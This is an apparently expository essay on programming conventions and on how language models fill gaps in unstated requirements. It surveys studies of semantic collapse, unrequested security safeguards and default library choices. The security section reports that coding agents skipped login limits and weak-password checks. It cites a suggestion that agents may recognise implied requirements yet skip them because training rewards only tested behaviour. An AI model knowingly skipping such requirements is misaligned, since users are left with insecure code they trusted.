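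Under the Linux kernel's coding-style document, a function's name determines how it reports its result. A function named after a command, such as `add_work`, returns 0 for success, and one named after a yes-or-no question, such as `pci_dev_present`, returns 1 for yes. A kernel programmer who sees a call to `table_add` can therefore guess how to test the result without opening the file that defines it.

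Lewis's definition leaves out some habits that programmers also call conventions. Putting the result of `realloc` in a separate variable is a good idea even if nobody else does it, because assigning it directly to the original pointer can lose the table. The habit is therefore an idiom but not a convention in Lewis's sense. The choice between a hash table and a trie also fits the game badly, since Ben can call `table_add` without knowing which one Ann used, though a shared habit would still help anyone who reads her code later. Some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and this seems right for C. GLib's policy of ending the program when memory runs out is partly a convention and partly a sensible decision for desktop software.

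Another objection, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, helps to explain why programmers so rarely discuss these choices. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention. A programmer who has only ever used GLib may similarly follow its convention for failed allocations without noticing that there was anything to decide.

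### What the requester leaves out

Ann could have told Ben all this, but it would have been odd. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Ann leaves out the error code because she expects Ben to find it in the file. If she had added "and return 0 on success", Ben might have wondered whether the other functions did something different, and gone to check.

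How much information is enough depends on the hearer. The same sentence would be too short for a contractor who had never seen the project, and Ann can easily misjudge what a new colleague knows.

The maxim also applies only to what the speaker has thought about. Ann may expect Ben to pick the usual error code, but she may never have considered what `table_remove` should do with a word that isn't there. Her message looks the same in both cases, so Ben can't use it to tell the choices she left to convention from the overlooked gaps that Gervasi and colleagues describe.

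### How conventions reach a newcomer

Ben can learn from the project's other files. A C project's *header files* list the functions that other files may call. If `xmalloc` is among them, he can guess that he needn't check its result, since many C projects give that name to a function that ends the program when memory runs out. The build file lists the libraries the program already uses. If GLib is one of them, he can use its hash table. Otherwise, he will probably use whatever table the project has, because his colleagues would want a good reason to add a library for one function.

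Programming tools also carry some conventions. Most large code editors let programmers store *templates*, fragments of code with blanks to fill in. But Allamanis and Sutton (2014) point out in *Mining Idioms from Source Code* that somebody has to collect the fragments first, and that less experienced programmers don't know which ones to use. A *linter* checks source code for suspicious or forbidden patterns without running it. It can flag `strncpy` or a missing brace, but only if somebody has written a rule for it.

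Many conventions never become rules. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) divides conventions into laws, which a team states and enforces, and mores, which arise from common practice without anyone stating them. Even the laws vary a great deal, and the researchers found 349 different configurations for a single code formatter in one collection of Java projects.

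Newcomers often learn a project's conventions in *code review*, where colleagues comment on a change before it enters the project. Allamanis and colleagues read 169 randomly chosen reviews from Microsoft in 2014, which contained 1,093 discussions. They found comments about conventions in 38% of the reviews, about names in 24% and about formatting in 9%. In a separate example they give, a Microsoft programmer submitted a working class with parameters called `res` and `str`. The reviewer objected that the names conveyed too little, and the programmer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`.

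By contrast, programmers mentioned fixing a convention violation in only 4% of 1,000 changes already accepted into eight open-source projects. The researchers think programmers and reviewers catch most violations earlier. This is plausible, but the real gap could be smaller, because the researchers compared Microsoft with open-source projects and programmers don't always mention such fixes when they describe a change.

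These reviews also bear on a dispute about Lewis's theory. Critics such as Margaret Gilbert say that it misses the sense in which people *ought* to follow a convention. Lewis anticipated this kind of objection in 1969 and argued that conventions tend to become norms, partly because people reproach those who break them. Programmers do this too, as when the reviewer of the Microsoft class found no fault in what the class did but still wanted it changed.

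Allamanis and colleagues also built Naturalize, a tool that learns a project's conventions from its code. To judge a name, it finds names used in similar surroundings elsewhere in the project and estimates which would be least surprising. If its confidence is too low, it suggests nothing. The researchers tested it on ten Java projects by hiding one file at a time, training the tool on the rest, and using it to recover the hidden file's names. When it had to make suggestions for half of the names, it was right 94% of the time. For spacing and line breaks, it was right 98% of the time when it had to make suggestions in half of the possible places. Naturalize could pick the half with the highest confidence, so these figures probably describe the more consistent parts of each project.

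The researchers then sent 18 of the tool's suggestions to five projects, which accepted 14. The developers of JUnit, a testing tool, rejected a proposal to rename a variable from `e` to `t`, saying that they should consistently use `e`. The researchers showed them places in their own code that used `t`, and the developers changed those to `e`. So a team can believe that it follows a convention, and enforce it on outsiders, without following it everywhere.

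### How predictable code is

If programmers settle open choices by convention, their code should be repetitive, and a reader who knows a project should often be able to guess what comes next. Hindle and colleagues (2012) measured this in *On the Naturalness of Software*. They divided code into *tokens*, its smallest units, such as a name, a number or a bracket. They used an *n-gram model*, which predicts each token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it by counting what followed those tokens in training code. After `for (i = 0; i < 10`, for instance, the model would predict `; i++) {`.

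Their measure was *cross-entropy*, the model's average surprise per token. For a piece of code *s* that consists of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, it is

*H*(*s*) = −(1/*n*) × [log₂ *p*(*a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ *p*(*a*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)]

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (The *n* here is the length of the code, whereas the *n* in "n-gram" is the length of the sequences that the model counts.) If every token had a probability of one in four, the cross-entropy would be 2 bits. If every token had a probability of one in 256, it would be 8 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

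Hindle and colleagues trained models on 90% of each collection of text and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. English measured just under 8 bits with the longest sequences. The ten Java projects were much more predictable, with some below 2 bits.

Java has a simpler grammar than English, so the difference might come from grammar rather than programmers' habits. To test this, the researchers trained a model on one Java project and measured how well it predicted the code in the other nine. If grammar were the whole explanation, the model should have predicted them about as well as its own project. Instead, every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's. The researchers found a similar pattern among applications for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, which they sorted into ten fields such as graphics, mail and networking. Cross-entropy was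 between 3 and 4.5 bits within a field, and typically between 5 and 5.5 bits across fields.

Conventions can be even more local than this. Tu and colleagues (2014) supplemented the n-gram model with a *cache*, a second set of counts taken only from nearby code. The more often the preceding tokens appear in the cache, the more weight the combined model gives it. In *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) extended the idea to the folders around a file. They trained their models on 107 Java projects and tested them on 38 others. In one test, meant to resemble the maintenance of an existing program, the model could also use every other file in the project and, with a cache, the earlier part of the file it had to predict.

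| Average surprise per token | No cache of the current file | Cache of the current file |
|---|---|---|
| All other code counts equally | 5.30 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Code in nearer folders counts for more | 2.94 bits | 2.23 bits |

At 5.30 bits, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 39 equally likely tokens, and at 2.23 bits, among about five. Giving more weight to neighbouring folders helped more than adding a cache of the current file. This fits Ben's decision to open the file with `table_add` before writing anything.

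Still, code can be predictable without being conventional. If a file mentions `customer` fifty times, a cache will predict the word well, but the repetition comes from the file's subject and not from any shared expectation. These models also predict the next token of a program that somebody has already begun, which is much easier than choosing a program from a one-sentence request. The results show that a project contains many regularities for a newcomer to copy, but the code reviews are better evidence that programmers expect newcomers to copy them.

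Unusual code is also more likely to be wrong. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues examined 7,139 bug fixes from ten Java projects in *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code*. They found that buggy code tended to be less predictable, and became more predictable once programmers had fixed it.

Counting tokens can't identify the idioms themselves, because they often have gaps. Allamanis and Sutton define an idiom as a fragment of code that recurs across projects and has a single purpose. They represent a program as a tree, in which a loop, for example, is a branch containing the statements inside it. Their tool, Haggis, keeps a fragment if treating it as a single unit makes the whole body of code more probable. Choosing the most frequent fragments instead would return ones too general to be interesting, since a loop of any kind is more common than a loop over an array.

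Allamanis and Sutton ran Haggis on 13 large Java projects and on code that uses 15 popular Java libraries. To check that the results weren't accidents of these files, they looked for the library idioms in 108,407 code fragments from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They found 67% of the idioms there, compared with 50% in the 13 projects. This is consistent with people sticking to the standard way of writing something when they explain it to strangers. Idioms also recurred somewhat more within a project, where they covered an average of 30% of the unseen code, than between projects that use the same library, where they covered 24%. These figures varied a lot from one project or library to the next.

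### Choosing a library

Many of the idioms that Haggis found belong to particular libraries. One opens a transaction in a database, does some work, and closes the transaction even if the work fails. Allamanis and Sutton measured the connection by comparing how often an idiom and a library appear in the same file with how often they would do so by chance:

*lift* = *P*(library and idiom) / (*P*(library) × *P*(idiom))

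A lift of 1 means that an idiom and a library are unrelated. General idioms, such as a common way of handling errors, were not closely tied to any library, but others were closely tied to one. A programmer who picks a library therefore also adopts a set of smaller choices, as the GLib version of `table_add` shows for C. But even an experienced programmer won't know the idioms of a library they have just started to use. On Android phones, for example, programs read database results through an object called a cursor, and a programmer who doesn't know the idiom for closing it may write code that slowly leaks memory.

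Choosing a library from scratch can take a lot of thought. Larios Vargas and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting third-party libraries*, interviewed 16 developers from 11 businesses, surveyed 115, and identified 26 technical, human and economic factors that influence the decision. Few programmers would weigh all 26 when they only need a hash table for a word counter. In an established project they seldom need to, because someone chose the library years ago and the rest of the code now depends on it.

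### When programmers do not share a convention

A convention settles a choice only for people who share it. Suppose Ann comes from kernel development, where a function reports a failed allocation to its caller, and Ben comes from GLib, where a failed allocation ends the program. Each prefers their own style, but both would rather share either style than mix the two. If Ann's function returns an error that Ben's code never checks, the count omits words. If Ben's function ends the program, Ann's code cannot save the results so far.

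| | Ben returns an error | Ben ends the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ann returns an error | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann ends the program | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses a game with the same payoffs, in which two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. In one equilibrium, each chooses at random, picking their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then choose the same restaurant only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3. Each would do better if they always ate together at the other's favourite, for a payoff of 1. If they toss a single coin and both obey it, they average 1.5 each. A team can get a similar benefit from any rule that everyone can see, such as one saying that the table functions return errors and only the main program may decide to stop.

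A new hire is better placed because they usually share the language and its common idioms with colleagues and lack only the project's habits. Hindle and colleagues' comparison of Java projects suggests that these habits are substantial. The new hire can copy most of them from the code and learn others in review, though some knowledge may never be written into the code, as the computer scientist Peter Naur argued. Even long experience doesn't guarantee a correct guess, since members of the C committee remember different rules for `realloc`.

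*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, because they have to coordinate with their past and future selves. If Ben starts a project alone, he has no existing code to copy, but he can decide that 0 means success, and next year he will be glad he stuck to it. He also brings habits from elsewhere, though these cover less than a project's own conventions would, at least for names. Allamanis and colleagues found that, on average, Java projects shared only 14.8% of their variable names. When they trained Naturalize on other projects as well, its suggestions improved by about 3% for variables and about 10% for function calls. Many of Ben's early choices will therefore be close to arbitrary, but anyone who joins later will treat them as the project's conventions.

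The hardest case is a freelance programmer who receives the word-count request from a stranger and doesn't know which community, if any, the client belongs to. The programmer can fall back on what most programmers do. *Automated Inference of Software Library Usage Patterns* (2016) describes a hypothetical freelancer, Aaron, choosing between two libraries for the screens of a web application. He prefers the one that other projects combine with the widest range of libraries, because it leaves more room to extend the program later. This rule is reasonable if the client's needs are typical, and many clients would never notice which library he chose.

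Popularity is less helpful for deciding how a program should behave. Knuth and Hanson were both expert programmers, but they disagreed about how to handle ties and capital letters. Knowing a dialect of C wouldn't have settled either question, since both answers are easy to write in any dialect. The freelancer could ask the client in a two-line message, which would take less work than rewriting the program. But people can only ask about choices they notice. The engineers who took the water level in the tank to be its minimum over four seconds didn't ask anyone because they didn't see that there was a choice to make.

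## What models do when the wanted behaviour is not stated

Like the freelancer, a language model that receives the word-count request must either ask a question or write a program that handles ties and capital letters in some particular way. Unlike the freelancer, a model will write a short program ten times for a few cents. If six programs stop at ten words and four print every tied word, the user learns that the request didn't specify how to handle ties. Several research tools use this kind of disagreement to detect unclear requests. Richter and Papadakis tested how reliable this method is and found that the ten programs often agree with one another and are all wrong.

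### The largest value in a mixed list

One exercise in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For the list `["pear", 3, 7.5, 5]`, the function could return 7.5, the largest number, or 5, the largest whole number, or it could treat every item as text and return "pear". Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number. The hidden tests check for the largest whole number, so these programs all fail. Because they agree, comparing them would not alert the user to a second reading.

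To measure how often this happens, Richter and Papadakis group the sampled programs by their outputs on a set of test inputs. *Semantic collapse* occurs when all the samples fall into one group even though the request allows several behaviours. It is benign if the requester wanted the shared behaviour and *detrimental* otherwise. A user who doesn't already know the right outputs cannot tell the two apart.

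The procedure for detecting collapse is simple:

1. Ask the model for a program and keep it.
2. Ask again, run the new program on every test input, and compare its outputs with those of the first.
3. If any output differs, stop. The task has not collapsed.
4. If all the outputs match, go back to step 2, until the model has written *k* programs in total. If no difference has appeared by then, count the task as collapsed.

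Stopping at the first difference saves money, since one program that differs is enough to rule out collapse. Richter and Papadakis usually set *k* to 10 and took the inputs from each benchmark's tests.

### What ten identical programs rule out

Suppose a model would choose Knuth's tie rule nine times in ten and Hanson's rule once in ten. The chance that ten independent samples all use Knuth's rule is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So more than a third of such experiments would show only one of the model's two answers.

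More generally, if each sample has a probability ε of behaving differently from the ones so far, the chance that *k* samples all miss the difference is (1 − ε)^*k*. To make this no larger than some small number δ, one needs

*k* = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Putting ε below 1% then takes log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07, or 299 identical samples. Richter and Papadakis round this to 300 and estimate that it would cost over $391 to run Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks, compared with about $13 for ten samples each.

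The same formula shows how little a smaller number of samples can establish:

| Identical samples | Highest remaining chance of another behaviour, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

When Qwen3-32B, an open model, worked from ambiguous versions of the MBPP tasks, 73.0% of the tasks looked collapsed after ten samples but only 23.8% did after 25, so most of the apparent collapse came from stopping too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell much less, from 59.8% to 52.6%.

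The bound also doesn't cover readings that the model never produces. If a model would never write a function that returns the largest whole number, ε is zero for that reading, and no number of samples would reveal it. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely continuations more common, helps a little. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%.

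### How often the shared answer is wrong

Richter and Papadakis tested these three models, all from 2025, on original and degraded task descriptions. For MBPP, they used the ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions that Larbi and colleagues prepared. They also used HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, and LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests. The table shows the share of tasks on which all ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs behaved alike and failed the tests.

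| Benchmark | Original description | Degraded description |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 11.1% | ambiguous 23.0%; incomplete 32.3%; contradictory 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across the three models, detrimental collapse on MBPP rose from about 10–11% of tasks to between 23% and 55%. The reported increases range from a factor of 1.45 to a factor of 5.53. The smallest fits only an original rate near 16%, the top of the 10–16% range that the paper gives elsewhere.

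The degraded descriptions made the programs more varied on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two programs would give different outputs on a random test input rose by a factor of 2.79. Disagreement between programs is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is poor evidence that the request was clear. A tool that questions the user only when samples disagree will miss collapsed tasks.

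On LiveCodeBench, however, degrading the descriptions had almost no effect on detrimental collapse, multiplying it by between 0.92 and 1.00. If misread intentions were the main cause of the collapse, removing information should have increased it. It seems more likely that many of these problems are hard and that the model's samples share the same mistake. The example inputs and outputs that come with contest problems may also supply some of the missing information. In either case, detrimental collapse measures consistent failure, and part of that failure is plain error rather than misread intention.

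On MBPP, the models may not have been wrong at all. Most people would probably agree with Claude that 7.5 is the maximum of the mixed list. When a description contradicts itself, the tests check for whichever demand was in the original task. Mitsui (2026) notes in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that hidden tests fix one reading before anyone consults the requester, whereas many real choices have no right answer until a person supplies one. The percentages therefore measure how often a model's one reading differs from the benchmark's, but not how often a sensible programmer would have done better, because nobody gave the same degraded descriptions to programmers.

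### Asking a second model, or writing tests

A user could instead put the request to several models. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote clear Python tasks to make them ambiguous. In one, a function must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it could keep one copy of each number, returning 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or drop every number that occurs more than once, returning 1, 3, 5.

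They then collected five programs per model for each description and counted how often two programs passed different tests. The models date from 2023 to January 2025. On tasks adapted from HumanEval, ambiguity raised GPT-4's disagreement with itself from 14.1% of pairs to 28.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 6.8% to 17.5%. Even with the ambiguous descriptions, then, most pairs from one model passed the same tests. (Two programs that fail the same test with different outputs count as agreeing, so the true rates may be higher.)

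Pooling the models gave more disagreement, but much of it was unrelated to ambiguity. The disagreement rate was 30.6% for the clear descriptions and 36.5% for the ambiguous ones. Models also disagree because some of them make mistakes, and a user who sees two different outputs can't easily tell whether ambiguity or a mistake caused the difference.

Separate models can also all make the same choice. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a small test by the security company in which Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 had to translate a C function into Python:

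```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same translation:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

On most machines, the largest value a C `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647. Adding one to it is undefined behaviour in C, while Python's whole numbers have no upper limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models mentioned the difference. A Python version that imitates a machine on which the number wraps round to the most negative value would look like this:

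```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return (n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31
```

A third version could raise an error. Trail of Bits argues that nobody can choose between them without knowing what the original programmer expected. The programmer may have known that `n` would always be small, or may have checked what their compiler did and relied on that behaviour elsewhere.

The company slightly overstates its case when it says that the translation changed the meaning of the code. The overflow is undefined, so the C standard allows any result, including the next number. For most users, the program that returns the next number is also the best of the three, because it is readable and correct for every ordinary input. But some C projects compile with an option that makes overflow wrap round. For them, the function has a defined result on overflow, which the translation does not preserve.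 A sentence saying that the translation assumes this option is off would have helped both groups.

Tests might expose such choices even if models don't announce them, and models can write tests too. Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one deliberately open choice and two reference programs that resolve it differently. One task asks for the volume of a sphere but doesn't say what to do with a negative radius. For a radius of −2, one reference program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task, for a total of 600 sets. In 42.7% of the sets, no test passed on one reference program and failed on the other. This figure ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across the models. A test with a radius of 3.5, for example, is reasonable but passes on both programs.

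### Which unstated requirements models meet

Collapse would matter less if models usually collapsed onto what people want. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt omits. They compiled 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and omitted the rest. A script or another model then checked the answers against all 20. The tested models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025.

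In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when it was left out, and 93.1% less often in the worst case.

Models did much better with format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, than with conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas if the trip crosses a border, but not otherwise. Models reached the 98% mark in 70.7% of cases for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that model developers build in common formatting preferences during training, whereas special cases are hard to predict.

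None of the three jobs involved writing a program, so the percentages may not apply to code, but the pattern probably does, at least in part. The word counter's tie rule and the treatment of a negative radius are both conditional requirements. The tie rule, for example, matters only when two words have equal counts.

An updated model can also stop meeting a requirement that the earlier version met by default. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, and found that performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that a reader can skim. Someone who had tested the May version and decided not to ask for skimmable text would have had no warning of the change.

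Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because the models met requirements less reliably when there were many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those met less often had no obvious conflict. Newer models may well handle long lists better.

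Newer agents still struggle when a whole project is described vaguely. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gives them deliberately vague requirements and a simulated user to question, and the best overall success rate was 38.2%. That figure alone doesn't show how many failures came from missing information and how many from weak programming. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing constraints than Claude Opus 4.8, but its overall score was a point lower.

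### When a vaguer description gives better code

Removing detail from a prompt does not always make the resulting code less correct. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered the descriptions of 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. One alteration deleted a single requirement, and another replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones. Ten models, the strongest being GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one program per version.

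Deleting a requirement lowered the pass rate by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. HumanEval tasks have short descriptions, while LiveCodeBench's contest problems often repeat information across the text, the list of constraints and the worked samples, so a requirement deleted from one part may still be clear from another.

The small change on LiveCodeBench also conceals many individual changes in both directions:

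| Change to the description | LiveCodeBench: fixed / broken | HumanEval: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | 41.1 / 43.0 | 7.9 / 19.5 |
| One requirement deleted | 29.4 / 38.7 | 4.7 / 24.0 |

These are average numbers of tasks per model. "Fixed" means that the program failed with the original description and passed with the altered one.

One of the fixed problems asks for the shortest journey that visits every city on a network of roads. The traveller has to cover the roads on the longest path between two cities once and every other road twice. In the sample, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path has a length of 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The first program instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14. Akli and colleagues then deleted the line that limited each road's length to 10⁹, and the new program correctly subtracted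 the longest path.

They think certain words and numbers lead a model to a memorised solution that doesn't fit the problem, and that here the large bound and a nearby overflow warning suggested the wrong formula. In another problem, about exchanging currencies, the program worked through the exchanges from the wrong end and got 3 instead of 5. It was correct when the problem said "resource" instead of "currency", perhaps because the financial term had suggested working backwards.

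These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading pairs of programs after the fact, and almost any change to a prompt can alter the output. Akli and colleagues point to 47 problems that improved in at least two models and got worse in none, but agreement between two models is weak evidence when there are ten models and over a thousand problems. After vaguer wording, 69 problems improved in two or more models, compared with about 58 expected if each model's improvements had fallen at random among the problems. After a deletion, 27 did, compared with about 31 expected. The researchers call the study exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm the causes.

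The road example also doesn't really involve an open choice. The correct answer is 11 with or without the bound, so deleting the bound changed how the model solved the problem, not what the wanted behaviour was. This suggests that an irrelevant detail can do harm, not that a user who cares about ties should avoid mentioning them. A worked example can settle a choice that the prose leaves open.

### Security settings nobody asked for

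The stakes are higher when the unstated behaviour is a safeguard. A web application with no limit on failed logins looks the same to its owner as one with a limit, until someone starts guessing passwords. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, to build a web application.

Each agent received six prompts in turn, covering accounts, file uploads, search, administration, messages from an outside service and preparation for public use. The prompts described the features in detail but deliberately left out many security settings. The first, for example, required an email address and a password for registration but gave no rules for an acceptable password. Each agent built the application three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript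 one, for 12 sessions in total. A *framework* is a ready-made skeleton for a program, with its own default settings.

Ong and Vikati then ran 33 attacks and checks against each finished application. Eight of them concerned safeguards that no prompt had requested:

| Unrequested safeguard | Sessions that had it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Login errors don't reveal whether an account exists | 12 |
| An uploaded file's name can't be used to reach other folders | 12 |
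| Search copes with a negative page number | 12 |
| Registration rejects the password "a" | 3 |
| Repeated failed logins trigger a delay or block | 0 |
| Three standard headers that tell browsers to take precautions (one test each) | 0 |

Claude Code passed 41.7% of these tests and Codex 39.6%. The scores would be higher if the three headers counted as one item, so the individual rows are more informative than the totals. Ong and Vikati conclude that "these agents are literal", which fits the missing login limit but not the first three rows. The agents handled some unusual inputs to the features they had to build, but were less likely to add a separate mechanism. The password check is an exception, since it tests an unusual input and the agents usually failed it. In most sessions, Claude Code protected stored passwords with a well-regarded method but accepted a single letter as a password.

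When the prompts did not specify a setting, the agents sometimes kept the framework's default. FastAPI, for example, automatically publishes a description of every address in the application and the data each one accepts. Both agents left this description public, even though the last prompt had asked them to prepare the application for production. An attacker could use it to find parts of the application to target. Five code scanners found no problems in any of the 12 sessions.

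Stating a requirement helped but did not guarantee that the model would meet it. On the 25 tests of requirements stated in the prompts, Claude Code scored 84.7% and Codex 83.3%. One prompt required the application to accept only two types of data file and reject everything else, but in two of its three Next.js sessions Claude Code built an application that accepted `.exe` files.

Ong and Vikati interpret the zeros cautiously because many companies limit logins in a separate service in front of the application, so leaving the limit out of the application can be a sensible choice. The agents could not have known whether such a service existed. The exact rates are also uncertain, since there were only 12 sessions and two frameworks. But Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports on another test in which missing login limits and weak protection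 against password guessing recurred across several agents and code bases.

Models can often write the safeguards they omit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that security benchmarks typically give an agent a task with no security requirements and then score the code with hidden security tests. The same model can often write a secure version when the prompt states the requirement, so a low score partly reflects what the prompt left out. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of prompts that differed only in an added security section. With that section, the model produced protections such as expiry dates for login tokens and safer cookie settings, and nobody edited the code afterwards.

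It is less clear why an agent would leave out something it can write. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise an implied requirement and skip it, because training that rewards passing tests doesn't reward untested behaviour, and because the software around the model often instructs it to make minimal changes. *SecureVibe* (2026) examines the steps an agent takes before finishing. Among working solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, the secure ones more often included a plan for the relevant threat, code to deal with it and a test of that code. The comparison doesn't establish that planning produces the safeguard, since an obvious threat might encourage both.

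## Which libraries and languages models choose when none is named

If a request for a word counter doesn't mention C, a model will probably answer in Python, and the core of the program may be a single line:

```python
Counter(words).most_common(10)
```

Python includes `Counter`, which keeps a count for each word, so the model doesn't have to choose between a hash table and a trie. The line also determines how ties are handled, because it stops at ten words and, when counts are equal, keeps those that appear first in the file. This differs from both Knuth's rule and Hanson's. Choosing a language can therefore settle several open choices at once, as choosing GLib does in C.

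### Python, NumPy and Flask

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of these choices in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. They tested eight models, all released by the end of 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The library experiment used 525 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark whose descriptions don't name any library used in the reference solution. Each model answered each task three times, giving 24 answers per task across all models. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in at least one of those answers for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. Individual models used it on between 76 and 165 of those 305 tasks. One task is to average short lists of random integers. NumPy does this correctly, but so does Python's standard library, which the user already has.

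The prompt told the models to use at least one external library, which could have inflated these numbers. But when the researchers dropped that instruction for two of the models, the same few libraries still dominated. Only a request to stick to the standard library made a clear difference.

Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. The researchers consider this narrow, because over 7,000 Python libraries have more than 100,000 downloads. But the reference solutions use only 34, so the low count may mostly reflect the benchmark.

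The better evidence comes from new projects, where the models had more freedom. Each model wrote the initial code for five kinds of Python project, 100 times each. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, from 2018, although FastAPI was gaining followers faster on GitHub. For a database project, nearly every answer from every model used the SQLAlchemy library.

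The researchers then left the language open too. On six sets of programming tasks, the models used Python for 90–97% of the problems. The researchers also described five projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, for which they considered Python a poor choice, mostly because speed mattered. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Some of these choices may be defensible, because the prompts asked only for "the initial code" and many programmers would start with a quick prototype in Python.

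### What models recommend and what they write

The prototype defence is weaker when a model itself recommends a different language or library from the one it used. Twist and colleagues also asked each model to rank the best languages or libraries for each project, and compared the ranking with what the model had used. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

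For libraries, 9 of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation, with values from 0.41 to 0.73, but none did for languages. Tau is a coarse measure for languages, because when a model writes Python 100 times out of 100, every other language ties for last. The language that a model recommended first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. For the trading platform, seven models recommended C++ first and the eighth recommended Rust, but seven of the eight then wrote mostly Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote mostly Java.

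The gap between the languages models recommended and the ones they used shrank when the recommendation came first. The researchers tested three prompt additions on two models, including a request for a ranked list of languages before the code. With these, the model's top recommendation became its most-used language in 23 of 30 cases. Qwen-2.5-Coder had written the trading platform in Python every time, but after listing the options it used C++ in 96% of its answers. So the models could recommend a suitable language but did not apply that recommendation when they went straight to code.

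Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in 13 models. They showed each model pairs of solutions to the same task, first as descriptions and then as code. The models often preferred one solution when reading the descriptions and the other when reading the code. Some of the more consistent models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so their stated preferences may also be unreliable.

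### What newer agents choose

The broadest evidence on newer agents comes from surveys by Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati, who also ran the security test of Claude Code and Codex. They publish as Amplifying, which sells private versions of the surveys to companies that make programming tools. The surveys are not academic studies, and Amplifying has a commercial interest in convincing people that agents now decide which tools succeed.

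Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, collected 2,430 answers from Claude Code, using three Claude models and four small starter projects. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool without naming a specific tool. Typical prompts were "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". Separate copies of Claude Code then read each answer and identified the main tool in 2,073 of them. In 136 of the remaining 357, the agent had asked a clarifying question instead of choosing a tool.

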